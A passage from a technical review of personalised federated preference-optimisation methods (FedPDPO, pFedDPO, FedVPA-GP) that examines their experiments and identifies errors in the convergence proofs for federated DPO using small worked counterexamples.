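In each round, every client first freezes the shared adapter and trains its private parameters for one pass over its data. It then freezes the private parameters, trains the shared adapter and sends it to the server. The private parameters can therefore learn some of what is specific to that client before the shared adapter trains on the same pairs.

### FedPDPO's results on non-IID data

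Zhu and colleagues compared FedPDPO with FedDPO and four older methods for personalised federated learning, all trained with DPO. Per-FedAvg trains a shared model that each client can adapt in a few local steps. FedAMP gives each client a mixture of the clients' models, weighted towards similar clients. FedPer and FedRep share the lower part of the network and keep the upper part or the head local. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs.

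| Method | Film reviews, 3 clients | Film reviews, 10 clients | Code, 3 clients | Code, 11 clients | Three datasets, 3 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 82.7 | 76.5 | 93.5 | 84.1 | 68.3 |
| Per-FedAvg | 83.4 | 78.8 | 94.2 | 85.4 | 69.9 |
| FedAMP | 82.8 | 77.4 | 93.4 | 87.1 | 68.0 |
| FedPer | 81.7 | 80.0 | 95.2 | 86.4 | 70.6 |
| FedRep | 82.2 | 80.4 | 95.0 | 88.3 | 69.3 |
| FedPDPO | 87.4 | 85.2 | 96.9 | 92.8 | 73.4 |

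FedPDPO scores highest in every comparison, and its lead over FedDPO grows as the number of clients increases and the clients become more specialised. The standard deviation between runs is at most 0.3 points. With TinyLlama, a model of 1.1 billion parameters, FedPDPO also scored higher than FedDPO on the three datasets, with 76.6 per cent against 72.4 per cent.

But the clients in these tests do not disagree. In the film reviews, the preferred continuation is always the more positive one. Zhu and colleagues sorted the pairs by how clearly the two continuations differ, so one client got easy pairs and another got hard ones. In the code data, secure code is always preferable to insecure code, and they split the data by programming language. In the last column, one client has questions answered from the web, one has Python tasks and one has general instructions. All three splits vary the prompts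 or the difficulty, and a single model could in principle satisfy every client.

Extra capacity may explain part of the lead. Each FedPDPO client trains about 39 million parameters, shares less than 1 per cent of them, and makes an extra pass over its data in every round to train the private parts. With ten film-review clients, FedPDPO reached 81.9 per cent without the reward head, so more than half of the gain over FedDPO came from the other components. Zhu and colleagues report no results for clients trained alone, which would show how much the clients gain from one another when so much of the trained model is private.

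Their tests of the adapter's size do suggest that sharing matters. When they raised the shared adapter's rank from 4 to 64, average accuracy over the five settings rose from 86.5 to 88.6 per cent. They describe rank 16 as worse than rank 8, but this is an arithmetic slip, because their figures average 87.2 per cent for both. They chose rank 8 to reduce communication.

### pFedDPO: a shared base and a personal adapter

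In Jiang and Sarkar's method, each client receives the shared base parameters θ, loads its own adapter ψ_i from local storage and trains both together for E steps. It sends back only the change in θ, and the server averages these changes across clients. Jiang and Sarkar keep the adapters private because averaging adapters that encode conflicting preferences could dilute all of them, and because an adapter trained on someone's choices may reveal those choices.

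This procedure does not assign common preferences to the base and personal ones to the adapter. Both train on the same pairs at the same time, and the adapter only adds a low-rank product to weight matrices that are also being trained. Each client's copy of the base therefore also learns that client's peculiarities, until the server averages the copies.

#### Residual diversity

To measure how much disagreement still reaches the base, Jiang and Sarkar imagine that each client's adapter is always the best one for the current base. Client i's loss is then

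F_i(θ) = min over ψ of L_i(θ, ψ),

and F is the average of the F_i. The residual diversity is the gradient diversity of these adapted losses:

κ²_eff = (1/N) Σ ‖∇F(θ) − ∇F_i(θ)‖².

In an invented example, two clients share a model with two base parameters. Their gradients differ from the average by ±0.5 in the first parameter and ±1.5 in the second, so κ² = 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. If each client can add a private shift to the second parameter, it adjusts that shift until its gradient there is zero. Only the difference in the first parameter remains, so κ²_eff = 0.25.

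This assumes that a shift in one parameter leaves the gradient in the other unchanged. Otherwise a private part can increase the disagreement. Suppose the clients' gradients agree in the first parameter, which is shared, but are +1 or −1 in the second, which is private, and average zero there. If moving the second parameter by 1 changes its own gradient by 1 and the first parameter's gradient by 2, each client removes its difference of 1 but creates a new one of 2. Diversity rises from 1 to 4. Jiang and Sarkar therefore claim κ²_eff ≤ κ² only to first order, for adapters that act in similar directions on all clients and interact weakly with the remaining parameters. They expect independently trained adapters to differ in direction, so the inequality has to be checked by measurement.

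Adapter placement also matters. In the experiments, the adapters modify only the attention matrices, so for small shifts they cannot remove disagreement that lies in the feed-forward layers or the embeddings, however high their rank.

#### When the trade pays

A real adapter takes only E steps per round and is never quite the best one. This biases the gradient that the client computes for the base. Jiang and Sarkar assume that the squared gradient in the adapter's own parameters is at most ε_a on average, and that a small gradient means the adapter is close to its optimum. They then adapt Jiang's theorem for FedDPO to obtain

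average ‖∇F‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηER) + 8Lηζ_g²/S + 16L²η²Eκ²_eff + 16L²η²E²ζ_g²/S + Cε_a,

where Δ is the distance of F from its lowest value at the start and C depends on how strongly adapter and base interact. Compared with Jiang's bound, κ²_eff has replaced κ², and the adapter-bias term Cε_a is new. The bound improves if

16L²η²E(κ² − κ²_eff) > Cε_a.

The condition is hard to meet. With full participation, the theorem allows step sizes up to 1/(16LE), where the factor in front of the bracket is 1/(16E). For E = 3 that is 1/48, so the adapters have to reduce diversity by more than 48 times the bias term. A smaller step size reduces the factor further, while the bias term shrinks only if the adapters get closer to their optimum. Private adapters should therefore help when clients differ strongly, a small adapter can express most of the difference, and a few local steps are enough to train it. Jiang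 and Sarkar have no formula for C, so nobody can check the condition in advance.

A smaller bound also would not mean that the clients have better models. FedDPO's bound is on the gradient of the loss L, while pFedDPO's is on the gradient of a different function, F. At its optimum, an adapter has removed the part of the base's gradient that it can express, so the base's gradient may be small just because the adapters did the learning.

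#### Experiments with five clients

Jiang and Sarkar trained DistilGPT-2 on five clients with 120 preference pairs each, using three local steps, 80 rounds and batches of four pairs, so each client went through its data eight times. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit questions, pFedDPO ended with a gradient norm of about 0.02, against 0.2 for FedDPO. Its training loss was slightly higher (0.06 against 0.05) and its average accuracy slightly lower (0.80 against 0.82). On HH-RLHF, pFedDPO's gradient norm was again lower, at about 0.2 against 0.4 to 0.6. Its accuracy there was about 0.95 in one plot, against 0.92 for FedDPO, but its average was only 0.90 to 0.92 in the plot of individual clients.

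These accuracies are measured on the same pairs the clients trained on. A private adapter gives each client more freedom to fit its own pairs, so pFedDPO should score higher here even if it learned nothing general. It has no clear advantage, which is disappointing for the method.

Chance alone could explain why the accuracy of the five clients on SHP ranged from about 0.75 to 0.85, which Jiang and Sarkar read as a sign of different preferences. If every client had a true accuracy of 0.8, accuracy measured on 120 pairs would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, and the best and worst of five clients would typically differ by 8 or 9 points. The adapters also had no systematic personal preferences to learn, because Jiang and Sarkar divided the pairs at random. They state this among their limitations, although they call the data non-IID elsewhere.

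Measured diversity on SHP fell from about 1,500 at the start to 350 by round 10 and between 150 and 200 by round 70. This fits the theory, but diversity also falls in ordinary training as the model learns to rank the pairs. Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge this but did not measure FedDPO's diversity for comparison. As a direct test, they propose computing the clients' gradients at the same base, once with the adapters switched on and once with them off. On HH-RLHF, diversity fell by only about half, from 900 to between 400 and 500, with large swings on the way.

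The adapter's rank had a small effect. Jiang and Sarkar expected a middle value to work best, because a larger adapter can absorb more disagreement but is harder to train in three steps. Of ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16, rank 4 gave the highest accuracy on SHP and rank 8 gave the lowest gradient norm. But all four accuracies were between 0.78 and 0.82, and each came from a single run. On HH-RLHF, the gradient norm kept falling up to rank 16, while accuracy hardly changed.

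Private adapters do not reduce communication, since every client still sends the whole base model. For DistilGPT-2, that is about 270 times as many numbers as FedPDPO sends. For a model with seven billion parameters, each message would be 13 gigabytes, the size LoRA was meant to avoid. Jiang and Sarkar suggest sending low-rank updates of the base model while keeping the personal adapters on each client, but they have not tried it.

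### FedVPA-GP: inferring what a user wants

With FedVPA-GP, clients train a selector that judges answers, much as in FedBis, and the server then uses it to train the policy. The selector has an extra input z, a vector of 32 numbers that represents the user's preferences. All clients jointly train an encoder that estimates z from a client's pairs of answers. For each pair, the encoder subtracts the model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. It outputs a probability distribution q_i over z, with a mean and a variance, because a few choices leave some doubt about what a user wants.

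The method builds on variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed for pooled data in 2024. Each client maximises

E[log p(choices | z)] − b KL(q_i ‖ p).

The first term rewards a vector that helps predict the user's choices. The second term penalizes, with weight b, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q_i is from a default distribution p, called the prior. Normally p is a bell curve centered on zero in every dimension.

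#### Posterior collapse

With little data, the penalty can outweigh the benefit. Suppose one dimension of z marks a user's type, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for one type and a mean of −2 and the same standard deviation for the other. The divergence from the standard bell curve is then 2.3. If knowing the type raises the log-probability of each choice by 0.1, a client with 13 pairs gains 1.3, which is less than the penalty at b = 1. The objective is then higher if q_i equals the prior, in which case z carries no information about the user, a problem known as posterior collapse. A client with 100 pairs gains 10, which is more than the penalty, so z still carries information about the user's type.

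Koo and colleagues used b = 0.01, though, which makes the penalty in this example only 0.023. Another cause they name may have mattered more in practice, which is that the vector receives hardly any gradient if the base model already predicts most choices well. For the smaller of their two models, they therefore hid the base model's prediction in half of the training steps.

#### The mixture prior and the orthogonal loss

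FedVPA-GP replaces the standard prior with a federated mixture prior. Clients send the mean and variance of their vectors to the server, which passes them to the next round's participants. The prior is the weighted sum of these distributions, Σ w_j N(μ_j, σ_j²), so the penalty is small for a user who resembles earlier participants. In the example, a prior with equal weights on both types reduces the divergence from 2.3 to 0.7, and 13 pairs are enough to make the vector worthwhile.

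Each client learns its own weights w_j for its peers, so that it can rely on similar users and ignore the others. During training, it adds random noise to the weights using Gumbel–softmax, which approximates picking one peer at random while still allowing the weights to be trained with gradients.

The orthogonal loss pushes different kinds of user apart. After each round the server sorts the clients' mean vectors into M groups of equal size, and every group has a prototype vector. A client adds the penalty

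‖z − p_k‖² + 0.1 ‖PPᵀ − I‖²

to its loss, where p_k is the prototype of its group and P contains all the prototypes as rows. The first part pulls the client's vector towards its prototype, and the second keeps the prototypes at right angles to one another. Koo and colleagues set M = 2 to match the two kinds of client in their data. In real use nobody would know this number beforehand.

The printed formula for the selector adjusts the base model's scores for "A" and "B" by amounts that depend only on the vector z. An adjustment that favours "A" favours whichever answer comes first, so it cannot make the selector prefer helpful answers to cautious ones. For the method to work, z must interact with the answers. The code may allow this, because the algorithm also includes a module that adds z to a model's input, and the server loads that module from the trained selector.

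#### Results on HH-RLHF

Koo and colleagues also tested FedVPL with the helpfulness and harmlessness clients. FedVPL has a user vector but uses the standard prior and no orthogonal loss. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won against an untrained baseline, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. The first two columns are for Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters, and the others are from a separate test with 20 clients, ten of whom joined after training.

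| Method | 10 clients | 100 clients | 20-client test: trained | 20-client test: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedBiscuit | 49 / 75 | 42 / 69 | 47 / 79 | 48 / 78 |
| FedVPL | 62 / 85 | 53 / 77 | 56 / 84 | 49 / 75 |
| FedVPA-GP | 66 / 89 | 55 / 82 | 65 / 94 | 63 / 91 |

With ten clients, FedVPL already achieves most of the gain over FedBiscuit. This is odd, because Koo and colleagues' plots show FedVPL's vectors for the two kinds of client collapsed into one cloud. An uninformative vector should not raise the helpfulness win rate by 13 points. Either the collapse is incomplete or something else in the selector helps. The mixture prior and the orthogonal loss matter more for new clients, for whom FedVPL does no better than FedBiscuit.

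FedVPA-GP performed about as well when one kind of client was rare as it did with an equal split. With eight helpfulness clients and two harmlessness clients, it won 68 and 87 per cent of comparisons. If the server's two groups were equal in size, three of the eight majority clients had the minority's prototype. Since this did little damage, the prototypes may not be essential, or the prompts alone may determine which kind of answer the policy gives.

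These win rates are less certain than they look. The settings allow up to 30 judged answers per evaluation, so a win rate of 66 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points. Koo and colleagues report margins of 1 to 3 points but do not explain how they obtained them. According to the printed instructions, the judge always chooses the answer that is "more helpful and harmless", so the two columns apparently differ only in their test prompts. The advantage over FedBiscuit is large and consistent enough to be credible, but the smaller advantage over FedVPL with ten or 100 clients is not.

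FedVPA-GP keeps less private than the other two designs. The server receives a summary of each user's preferences, uses it to sort users, and passes it on to other clients. The summary is only 256 bytes, so it takes little bandwidth to send, but it describes the very preferences a user might want to hide.

### Personalising after training

Supporters of averaging propose instead to train the finished shared model further on each client's own preference pairs, which requires no private part during federated training. Kim and colleagues point out that researchers who train one model per group had not checked whether those models are better starting points than a single shared one. Kim (2026) made this comparison for reward models in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*.

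Kim used 34 TL;DR labellers and 40 simulated clients. The simulated clients formed four equal groups with different tastes for difficulty and humour, as in the earlier test of FedBiscuit's grouping. The clients first trained with FedAvg for 200 rounds and then fine-tuned separately. On the simulated data, the shared model began at about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, while the models trained per group began higher. After about ten local updates, the clients who had started from the shared model were ahead in all four groups, and their lead generally widened. They eventually overtook even clients who had started from a model trained by federated learning within their true group. The shared model was also the best starting point for the TL;DR labellers and for simulated clients in groups of unequal size.

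These results support the idea that a model has a common part and a personal part, but not that the two must be separated during training. A plausible explanation is that the shared model learned to recognise simplicity and humour from everyone's data, and its errors were mostly about which of them a given client wanted, which a few updates can correct. Kim also found that a shared model trained centrally on the pooled data was a worse starting point than the federated one. He suggests that conflicting preferences in the same batch give the model inconsistent signals, whereas federated clients first learn from their own consistent data.

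FedPDPO and pFedDPO therefore still need to be compared with a FedDPO model that each client has fine-tuned. Zhu and colleagues tested their personalised models against a FedDPO model that no client had adapted, and so did Jiang and Sarkar. Ten or twenty steps of fine-tuning by each client might have removed some or all of FedPDPO's lead. Kim's evidence comes from reward models, so it does not settle whether the same is true of policies.

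### Little data, new users and harmful preferences

The private part of a model has to learn from its own user's data, and some users supply very little. Ten updates in Kim's experiments used 160 pairs, and his simulated clients had about 1,200 pairs each for training. FedPDPO's eleven code clients had an average of about 380, and the Chatbot Arena users in FedLLM-Bench have 13. Nobody has shown that a private output layer with 38 million parameters, or even an adapter with 147,000, can learn a person's general preferences from 13 choices instead of memorising those choices. FedVPA-GP should work best with so little data because it has to estimate only 32 numbers, but its tests hardly examined this. If Koo and colleagues used all of HH-RLHF, each of their 100 clients had more than a thousand pairs.

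A new client has no private part of the model yet. With pFedDPO, it can start from the base alone, but the base was trained alongside other clients' adapters, and Jiang and Sarkar do not report how well it works without one. A new FedPDPO client can use the original output layer, but that layer may not suit a shared adapter that has adjusted to many different output layers. FedVPA-GP can infer a vector for a new client, but it needs some of that person's choices, and the new clients in its experiment belonged to the same two types as the old ones.

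Personalisation also removes a safeguard. Averaging can suppress minority preferences, but it also limits the influence of a client who rewards abuse, bias or dangerous advice. Jiang and Sarkar warn that private adapters may encode such preferences, and Koo and colleagues fear "filter bubbles" in which a model confirms its user's harmful views. The experiments do not measure this risk. Koo and colleagues treat harmlessness and helpfulness as two preferences that vary between users, so dangerous requests from users whose vectors indicate a preference for helpfulness would test it directly, but their win rates do not separate these cases.

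Jiang and Sarkar recommend monitoring the adapters or auditing them periodically. This conflicts with their reason for keeping the adapters on the device, where the server can't see them. A malicious client could use its hidden adapter to disguise the purpose of a harmful update to the shared base. An operator could run safety tests on the device and receive only the results, but would then have to trust the client to run them honestly. With FedVPA-GP, the server trains the policy and can test its answers for any user vector, but only because users give up more privacy.

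## What the convergence theorems for federated DPO prove

The convergence bound for pFedDPO adapts a theorem about plain FedDPO. Jiang presented that theorem at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as part of what the paper describes as the first convergence analysis of distributed DPO. The theorem is meant to show how the stationarity gap depends on the number of local steps, the number of rounds, participation and gradient diversity. But the proof contains an error, and the printed bound can be too small when clients take many local steps or when some miss a round. The older theory of federated training supports a corrected version.

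### Assumptions

Jiang assumes that every client's loss is smooth with constant L, that minibatch gradients are correct on average with an error variance of at most ζ_g², and that the gradient diversity is at most κ² for every θ. These assumptions are standard in federated learning, and the convergence argument uses nothing else about DPO. To calculate L and ζ_g² for DPO, Jiang also assumes that the policy is log-linear and picks one token at a time, and that correlations between tokens fade with distance.

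The theorems cover plain gradient steps on all of a model's parameters. Jiang leaves LoRA adapters and adaptive optimisers such as Adam to future work. But most federated experiments with language models train adapters, and Jiang's own experiments use AdamW, a variant of Adam, with clipped gradients.

### The constants for DPO

An answer of H tokens has H token gradients, one for the log-probability of each token given the text before it. Their sum is the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability. Let ζ_φ² be a bound on the mean squared length of one token gradient. If the token gradients were uncorrelated, the mean squared length of their sum would be at most ζ_φ²H. To allow for correlation, Jiang multiplies this by

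C_mix = 1 + 2C₀ς/(1 − ς),

where C₀ is a constant of at least 1 and ς, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the correlation shrinks with each further token of distance. With C₀ = 1 and ς = 0.9, C_mix is 19.

The vector v in the DPO gradient is the difference between two such sums, so its mean squared length is at most 4C_mix ζ_φ²H. Since the DPO gradient is never longer than β‖v‖, Jiang sets

ζ_g² = 4β²C_mix ζ_φ²H.

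The smoothness constant has two parts, which match the two parts of the DPO loss's curvature:

L = (β²C_mix + 2β) ζ_φ²H.

The β² term comes from the sigmoid weight, which changes with the margin, and the 2β term comes from the curvature of the log-probabilities. Doubling the length of the answers doubles both constants and halves the largest step size the theorem permits, which is inversely proportional to L.

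Jiang writes that L grows as β², but this holds only when C_mix is well above 2/β. With β = 0.2 and C_mix = 1, L is 0.44 ζ_φ²H, and the term linear in β contributes 0.40 of the 0.44.

The assumption that correlations between token gradients fade with distance is less well justified than it looks. Jiang defends it by arguing that a policy's own states and actions become nearly independent over time. If the policy writes the answers itself, the assumption is not needed, because the expected token gradient is zero whatever text came before, so the token gradients are uncorrelated. DPO, however, trains on fixed answers that other people or models wrote. If these are consistently more formal than the policy's own, for example, most tokens push the parameters in the same direction. The correlation then does not fade with distance, and the squared length of the summed gradients can grow as H² instead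 of H.

Despite its name, Jiang's ζ_g² bounds the mean squared length of the whole gradient, of which the variance is only one part. The same bound applies to the gradient diversity, so κ² never exceeds ζ_g² in Jiang's DPO setting.

### Theorem 5.1, term by term

For step sizes up to S/(16LNE), Jiang's Theorem 5.1 states that

average stationarity gap ≤ 2Δ/(ηER) + 8Lηζ_g²/S + 16L²η²Eκ² + 16L²η²E²ζ_g²/S,

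where Δ is the height of the starting loss above its minimum. The average runs over the models that the server holds at the start of each round. A small average means that at least one of these models has a small gap, which need not be the last one.

Corollary 5.2 gives a tighter version for full participation and step sizes up to 1/(8LE):

average stationarity gap ≤ 2Δ/(ηER) + 2Lηζ_g²/N + 8L²η²Eκ².

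The table compares Theorem 5.1 with the standard theory, leaving out constant factors.

| Source of error | Theorem 5.1 | Standard theory |
|---|---|---|
| Progress still to be made from the starting model | Δ/(ηER) | Δ/(ηER) |
| Batch noise | Lηζ_g²/S | Lηζ_g²/S |
| Drift from differences between clients | L²η²Eκ² | L²η²E(E − 1)κ² |
| Drift from batch noise | L²η²E²ζ_g²/S | L²η²(E − 1)ζ_g² |
| Clients left out of a round | – | LηEκ²(1 − S/N)/S |

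The first two rows agree, but in the two drift rows Theorem 5.1 mistakenly swaps the powers of E. In the derivation of the standard bound, steady differences between clients made the squared distance grow as E², and random errors made it grow only as E. Jiang gets E² for the random errors because the proof treats the errors of successive steps as if they could all point the same way.

Theorem 5.1 also divides the noise-driven drift by S, but averaging over more clients doesn't remove this drift. Averaging reduces the noise in the server's update, but each client still computes its gradients at parameters that noise has moved, which can bias the average however many clients take part. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) finds the expected pattern for a related algorithm that doesn't use preference data. Its bound on the squared drift after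 t local steps is proportional to t², and only one of its three error terms, the variance of the gradient estimates, falls as more clients join.

### The error in the proof

The standard proof averages the clients' gradients before it measures the error, so their differences cancel as long as the clients are at the same parameters. Jiang instead measures how far each client's gradient is from the shared gradient and then averages the squared distances. Squared distances cannot cancel. Even before any client has moved, their average equals the gradient diversity. The proof therefore arrives at a different bound, which is equation 71 in the appendix:

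average stationarity gap ≤ 2Δ/(ηER) + 2κ² + 4L²η²E²ζ_g² + 2Lηζ_g²/S.

This bound is valid. The derivation drops a factor of E in one line and restores it in another, and it omits a factor when bounding the squared length of the server's move, but doing the same steps carefully gives the same result. The difficulty is that the bound includes a term, 2κ², that stays the same regardless of the step size or the number of training rounds.

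To get from equation 71 to Theorem 5.1, Jiang replaces this term using the inequality

2κ² ≤ 16L²η²Eκ² + 4Lηζ_g²/S

and writes that it holds "by choosing η small". But both terms on the right shrink to zero with η while the left side does not change, so a small η makes the inequality false unless κ is zero. It can hold only if η is large enough, and the theorem limits how large η may be. Even at the largest permitted step size, ζ_g² would have to be nearly 8NE times κ². With five clients and three local steps, as in Jiang's experiments, that is a factor of about 119.

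A remark after the proof describes Theorem 5.1 as a "coarsened upper bound" that regroups lower-order terms and absorbs constants. This does not justify the step, because 2κ² is not of lower order. With small step sizes and many rounds, it is the only term of equation 71 that remains.

Equation 71 proves little about convergence. In the earlier case of two equal groups with opposite labels, every client's gradient stays β‖v‖/2 from the average, and the shared gradient is never longer than that. The gap is therefore at most κ² for every model, trained or not, so a guarantee that it is at most 2κ² adds no information about the trained model.

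### A check with two quadratic clients

Corollary 5.2 may still be true despite the error in the proof, but it can be tested on the two parabolas used earlier, ½x² and 2(x − 1)². This test is not in Jiang's paper, and it applies to the general argument for smooth losses, since the parabolas are not DPO losses.

The larger curvature is 4, so L = 4. Both clients take E = 1,000 exact gradient steps per round, with the largest step size the corollary permits, η = 1/(8LE) = 1/32,000. Training starts at the shared optimum, x = 0.8. There is no noise or starting error, so the corollary's first two terms are zero and the limit is 8L²η²Eκ².

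Over one round, client A keeps 96.92 per cent of its distance from 0 and client B keeps 88.25 per cent of its distance from 1. FedAvg therefore settles at

x = 0.1175 / (0.0308 + 0.1175) = 0.7925.

The slope of the shared loss is 2.5x − 2, or about −0.0187 at this point, and its square is 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. The gradient diversity at the optimum is 0.64, which gives a limit of 0.8 × 10⁻⁴, so the squared slope is more than four times the limit.

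The bound κ² has to hold at every point, so the table below uses 0.72, the highest diversity on the interval that the two local models visit. Both losses could continue with a curvature of 2.5 outside that interval without affecting the run, and 0.72 would then be a valid bound everywhere. Every row uses a step size of 1/(32E).

| Local steps E | FedAvg settles at | Squared gradient there | Limit from Corollary 5.2 |
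|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7932 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 90 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 0.7926 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.7925 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.90 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 0.7925 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 × 10⁻⁴ |

A client that takes ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, ends up in almost the same place, so the error hardly changes from row to row. The printed limit falls by a factor of ten each time because it contains η²E where it should contain η²E². With η²E², the limit would stay near 0.09 and hold in every row, though it would be far larger than the error.

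The corollary bounds the average squared gradient over all rounds, which starts at zero because training starts at the optimum. At E = 1,000, the average exceeds the bound after about 20 rounds and then approaches 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. Theorem 5.1 fails in the same way. With S = N = 2, it permits half the step size. The squared gradient then settles at about 8.8 × 10⁻⁵, above the theorem's bound of at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

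Setting ζ_g² to zero does not explain the discrepancy. In Jiang's DPO setting, ζ_g² bounds the whole squared gradient, so zero may be too low. The clients' squared gradients are at most 0.86 over the range the models visit. Using 0.86 for ζ_g² raises the corollary's limit at E = 1,000 to about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is still well below the true gap.

The same reasoning applies to DPO losses. If ηE stays fixed while E grows and the clients train for many rounds, every term in the corollary approaches zero, but FedAvg approaches one fixed point. This point is generally not the shared optimum when the clients' gradients conflict at that optimum and their curvatures differ. The earlier example of two clients with different length preferences meets both conditions, and its loss is a log-linear DPO loss.

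With Jiang's generous values of L and ζ_g², though, the violation may appear only at numbers of local steps too large to be practical. At three or ten local steps, the factor of 8 in the corollary easily makes up for the missing E, as the first row of the table shows. The error matters mainly to readers who use the theorem to decide how far to raise E, because the printed bound makes long local training look safer than it is.

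### Clients left out of a round

Theorem 5.1 is meant to cover partial participation, but its bound has no term for the error that arises when the selected clients do not represent all clients. The bound can therefore fail even with a single local step, when there is no client drift.

As an example, two clients have losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². Their average loss is smallest at x = 0, L is 1, and the gradient diversity is exactly 1 at every x. In each round the server picks one client at random, and that client takes one exact gradient step with step size η. The model's mean squared distance from 0, which is also the stationarity gap, settles at η/(2 − η).

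With a step size of η = 0.01, the gap is 0.0050, but the bound printed in Theorem 5.1 is 16η² = 0.0016. With η = 0.001, the gap is 0.0005 and the bound is 0.000016. The gap exceeds the bound by a larger factor at smaller step sizes because the gap is proportional to η and the bound to η².

The missing term can be derived from how far clients move in a round. Over E local steps, a client moves about ηE times its own gradient. Sampling S of N clients therefore adds about η²E²κ²(1 − S/N)/S to the variance of the server's update, which contributes about LηEκ²(1 − S/N)/S to the gap through the curvature of the loss. This term is proportional to E and is zero when all clients participate (S = N).

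The omission does no harm for Jiang's DPO constants as long as E is at most about 8. Those constants make ζ_g² at least as large as κ², so the batch-noise term, 8Lηζ_g²/S, also covers the sampling error. With more local steps and a small η, the term may be too small to cover it.

### Training from stale models

In a real deployment, a phone may finish its training several rounds after it received the model. Jiang therefore lets each selected client start from a shared model that is up to q_max rounds old. The server still replaces its current model with the average of the results. Theorem 5.4 gives the bound

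average stationarity gap ≤ 2Δ/(ηER) + O(ηζ_g² + ηEκ²/S + ηC_q q_max),

where C_q limits how far the shared model moves per round of delay. Jiang estimates C_q as a constant times η²E(κ² + ζ_g²).

This estimate leaves out the shared gradient, the most basic reason the model moves. With identical clients and no noise, the estimate would be zero, but the model would still move in every round until it reached an optimum. The proof also adds half the squared gradient to the loss in each round, while ordinary training removes only ηE/2 times the squared gradient. Since ηE is usually far below 1, the added amount exceeds the progress the proof is supposed to establish.

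A simple case shows that staleness can slow training more than the theorem's bound allows. Suppose all clients have the same loss ½x², use exact gradients and always start from the model of q rounds ago. Training then splits into q + 1 independent sequences of models, each advancing once every q + 1 rounds, so it takes q + 1 times as long. For small steps, the average gap over a long run is about (q + 1)Δ/(ηER). With Jiang's estimate of C_q, the theorem's other terms are zero, so its bound is only 2Δ/(ηER). For q = 5, the true gap is about three times the bound.

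Staleness therefore multiplies the number of rounds needed, whereas in the theorem it only adds a small penalty. Jiang acknowledges that stale models did more harm in one of the experiments than the theorem suggests. Part of the problem is how the server combines the results. It could instead collect the change each client made and add the average change to the current model. In the example with identical clients, this would remove nearly all of the slowdown for small steps.

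Jiang also gives a bound for a version without a server, in which clients average with their neighbours. The bound's error terms grow as the network becomes less well connected.

### The lower bound

Jiang's Theorem 5.5 gives a lower bound, which is a limit on how small the error can be in the worst case. For some family of losses, any algorithm that uses at most S clients per round and at most E local steps per client must leave a gap of order Eκ²/S or of order ζ_g/√(SR). Jiang concludes that the dependence on diversity and local steps is "intrinsic" to distributed preference optimisation.

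The Eκ²/S term in Theorem 5.5 cannot be right as stated. An algorithm allowed up to E local steps can choose to take just one, so raising E cannot increase the smallest error it can reach. The term also contradicts Theorem 5.1. Without noise, the upper bound in Theorem 5.1 falls to zero as η shrinks and R grows, which would be impossible if every algorithm had to leave a gap of order Eκ²/S.

Jiang's proof uses two equal groups of clients with the losses ½‖θ − z‖² and ½‖θ + z‖². Their optima lie on opposite sides of zero, each at distance α from it, so κ² = α². But the two losses have the same curvature, so if all clients take part, FedAvg reaches the shared optimum for any number of local steps, as in the earlier example of two parabolas.

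If only S of the N clients take part, sampling does cause an error. Let a = (1 − η)^E be the fraction of its distance from its own optimum that a client keeps after E local steps. For step sizes below 1, the mean squared gradient settles at

κ² · (1 − a)/(1 + a) · (N − S)/((N − 1)S).

More local steps reduce a and increase the error, but the error never exceeds κ²/S, however large E becomes. The error also goes to zero as η goes to zero. The example therefore doesn't support a factor of E in the error or the claim that the error is unavoidable.

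The factor of E comes from a scaling error in the proof. Jiang estimates the squared bias as (ηEα)²/S, which is η²E²κ²/S. The proof then sets η proportional to 1/E to keep training stable and concludes that the bias is of order Eκ²/S. But this makes ηE constant, so the estimate is of order κ²/S.

The noise term, ζ_g/√(SR), has a familiar form, because the number of gradients limits how fast any method can average out noise. However, S clients that each compute E gradients in each of R rounds produce SER gradients in total, so the limit should be of order ζ_g/√(SER), which is smaller by a factor of √E.

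The lower bounds described earlier, from Karimireddy and colleagues and from Woodworth and colleagues, by contrast, apply only to plain averaging, shrink with more rounds and do not grow with E. They show that more local steps cannot fully replace communication, which is a weaker claim than Jiang's but has been proven.

### What remains of the results

Jiang's main conclusion still holds, although it follows from the older theory. FedDPO needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds to bring the average gap below ε, because if E is fixed and the step size is proportional to 1/√R, every term in the standard bound is at most of order 1/√R, including the term for clients left out. The bound requires a smooth loss and a finite κ², and log-linear DPO satisfies both conditions if the features are bounded.

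Jiang's advice on the step size is also better than the bound it supposedly follows from. To reach a gap of ε, Jiang recommends a step size of at most about √ε/(LEκ). The correct drift term, which contains E², requires this limit, but the printed term would allow a step size √E times as large. The advice is incomplete for partial participation, where the sampling error also limits the step size to about εS/(LEκ²).

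Under the assumption that correlations between tokens fade, the formulas for L and ζ_g² indicate that long answers and a high β are the main properties of DPO that make large steps risky. The formulas do not affect the powers of E, S and R, which are the same as for any other smooth loss. Federated DPO therefore adds only constants to the general theory, and so far these apply just to log-linear policies.

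Neither the paper's ICML listing nor Jiang's project page mentions a correction. Jiang and Sarkar reuse the uncorrected bound for pFedDPO, replacing κ² with κ²_eff. They also cite Jiang's five supporting lemmas, but none of these produces the term 16L²η²Eκ², which comes only from the faulty inequality. The valid part of the argument gives pFedDPO a bound containing 2κ²_eff, which again does not shrink with the step size.

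The idea behind pFedDPO does not depend on this error. If private adapters reduce the disagreement that reaches the shared base, they should also reduce the correct drift term. With that term, adapters improve the bound under full participation if

cL²η²E(E − 1)(κ² − κ²_eff) > Cε_a,

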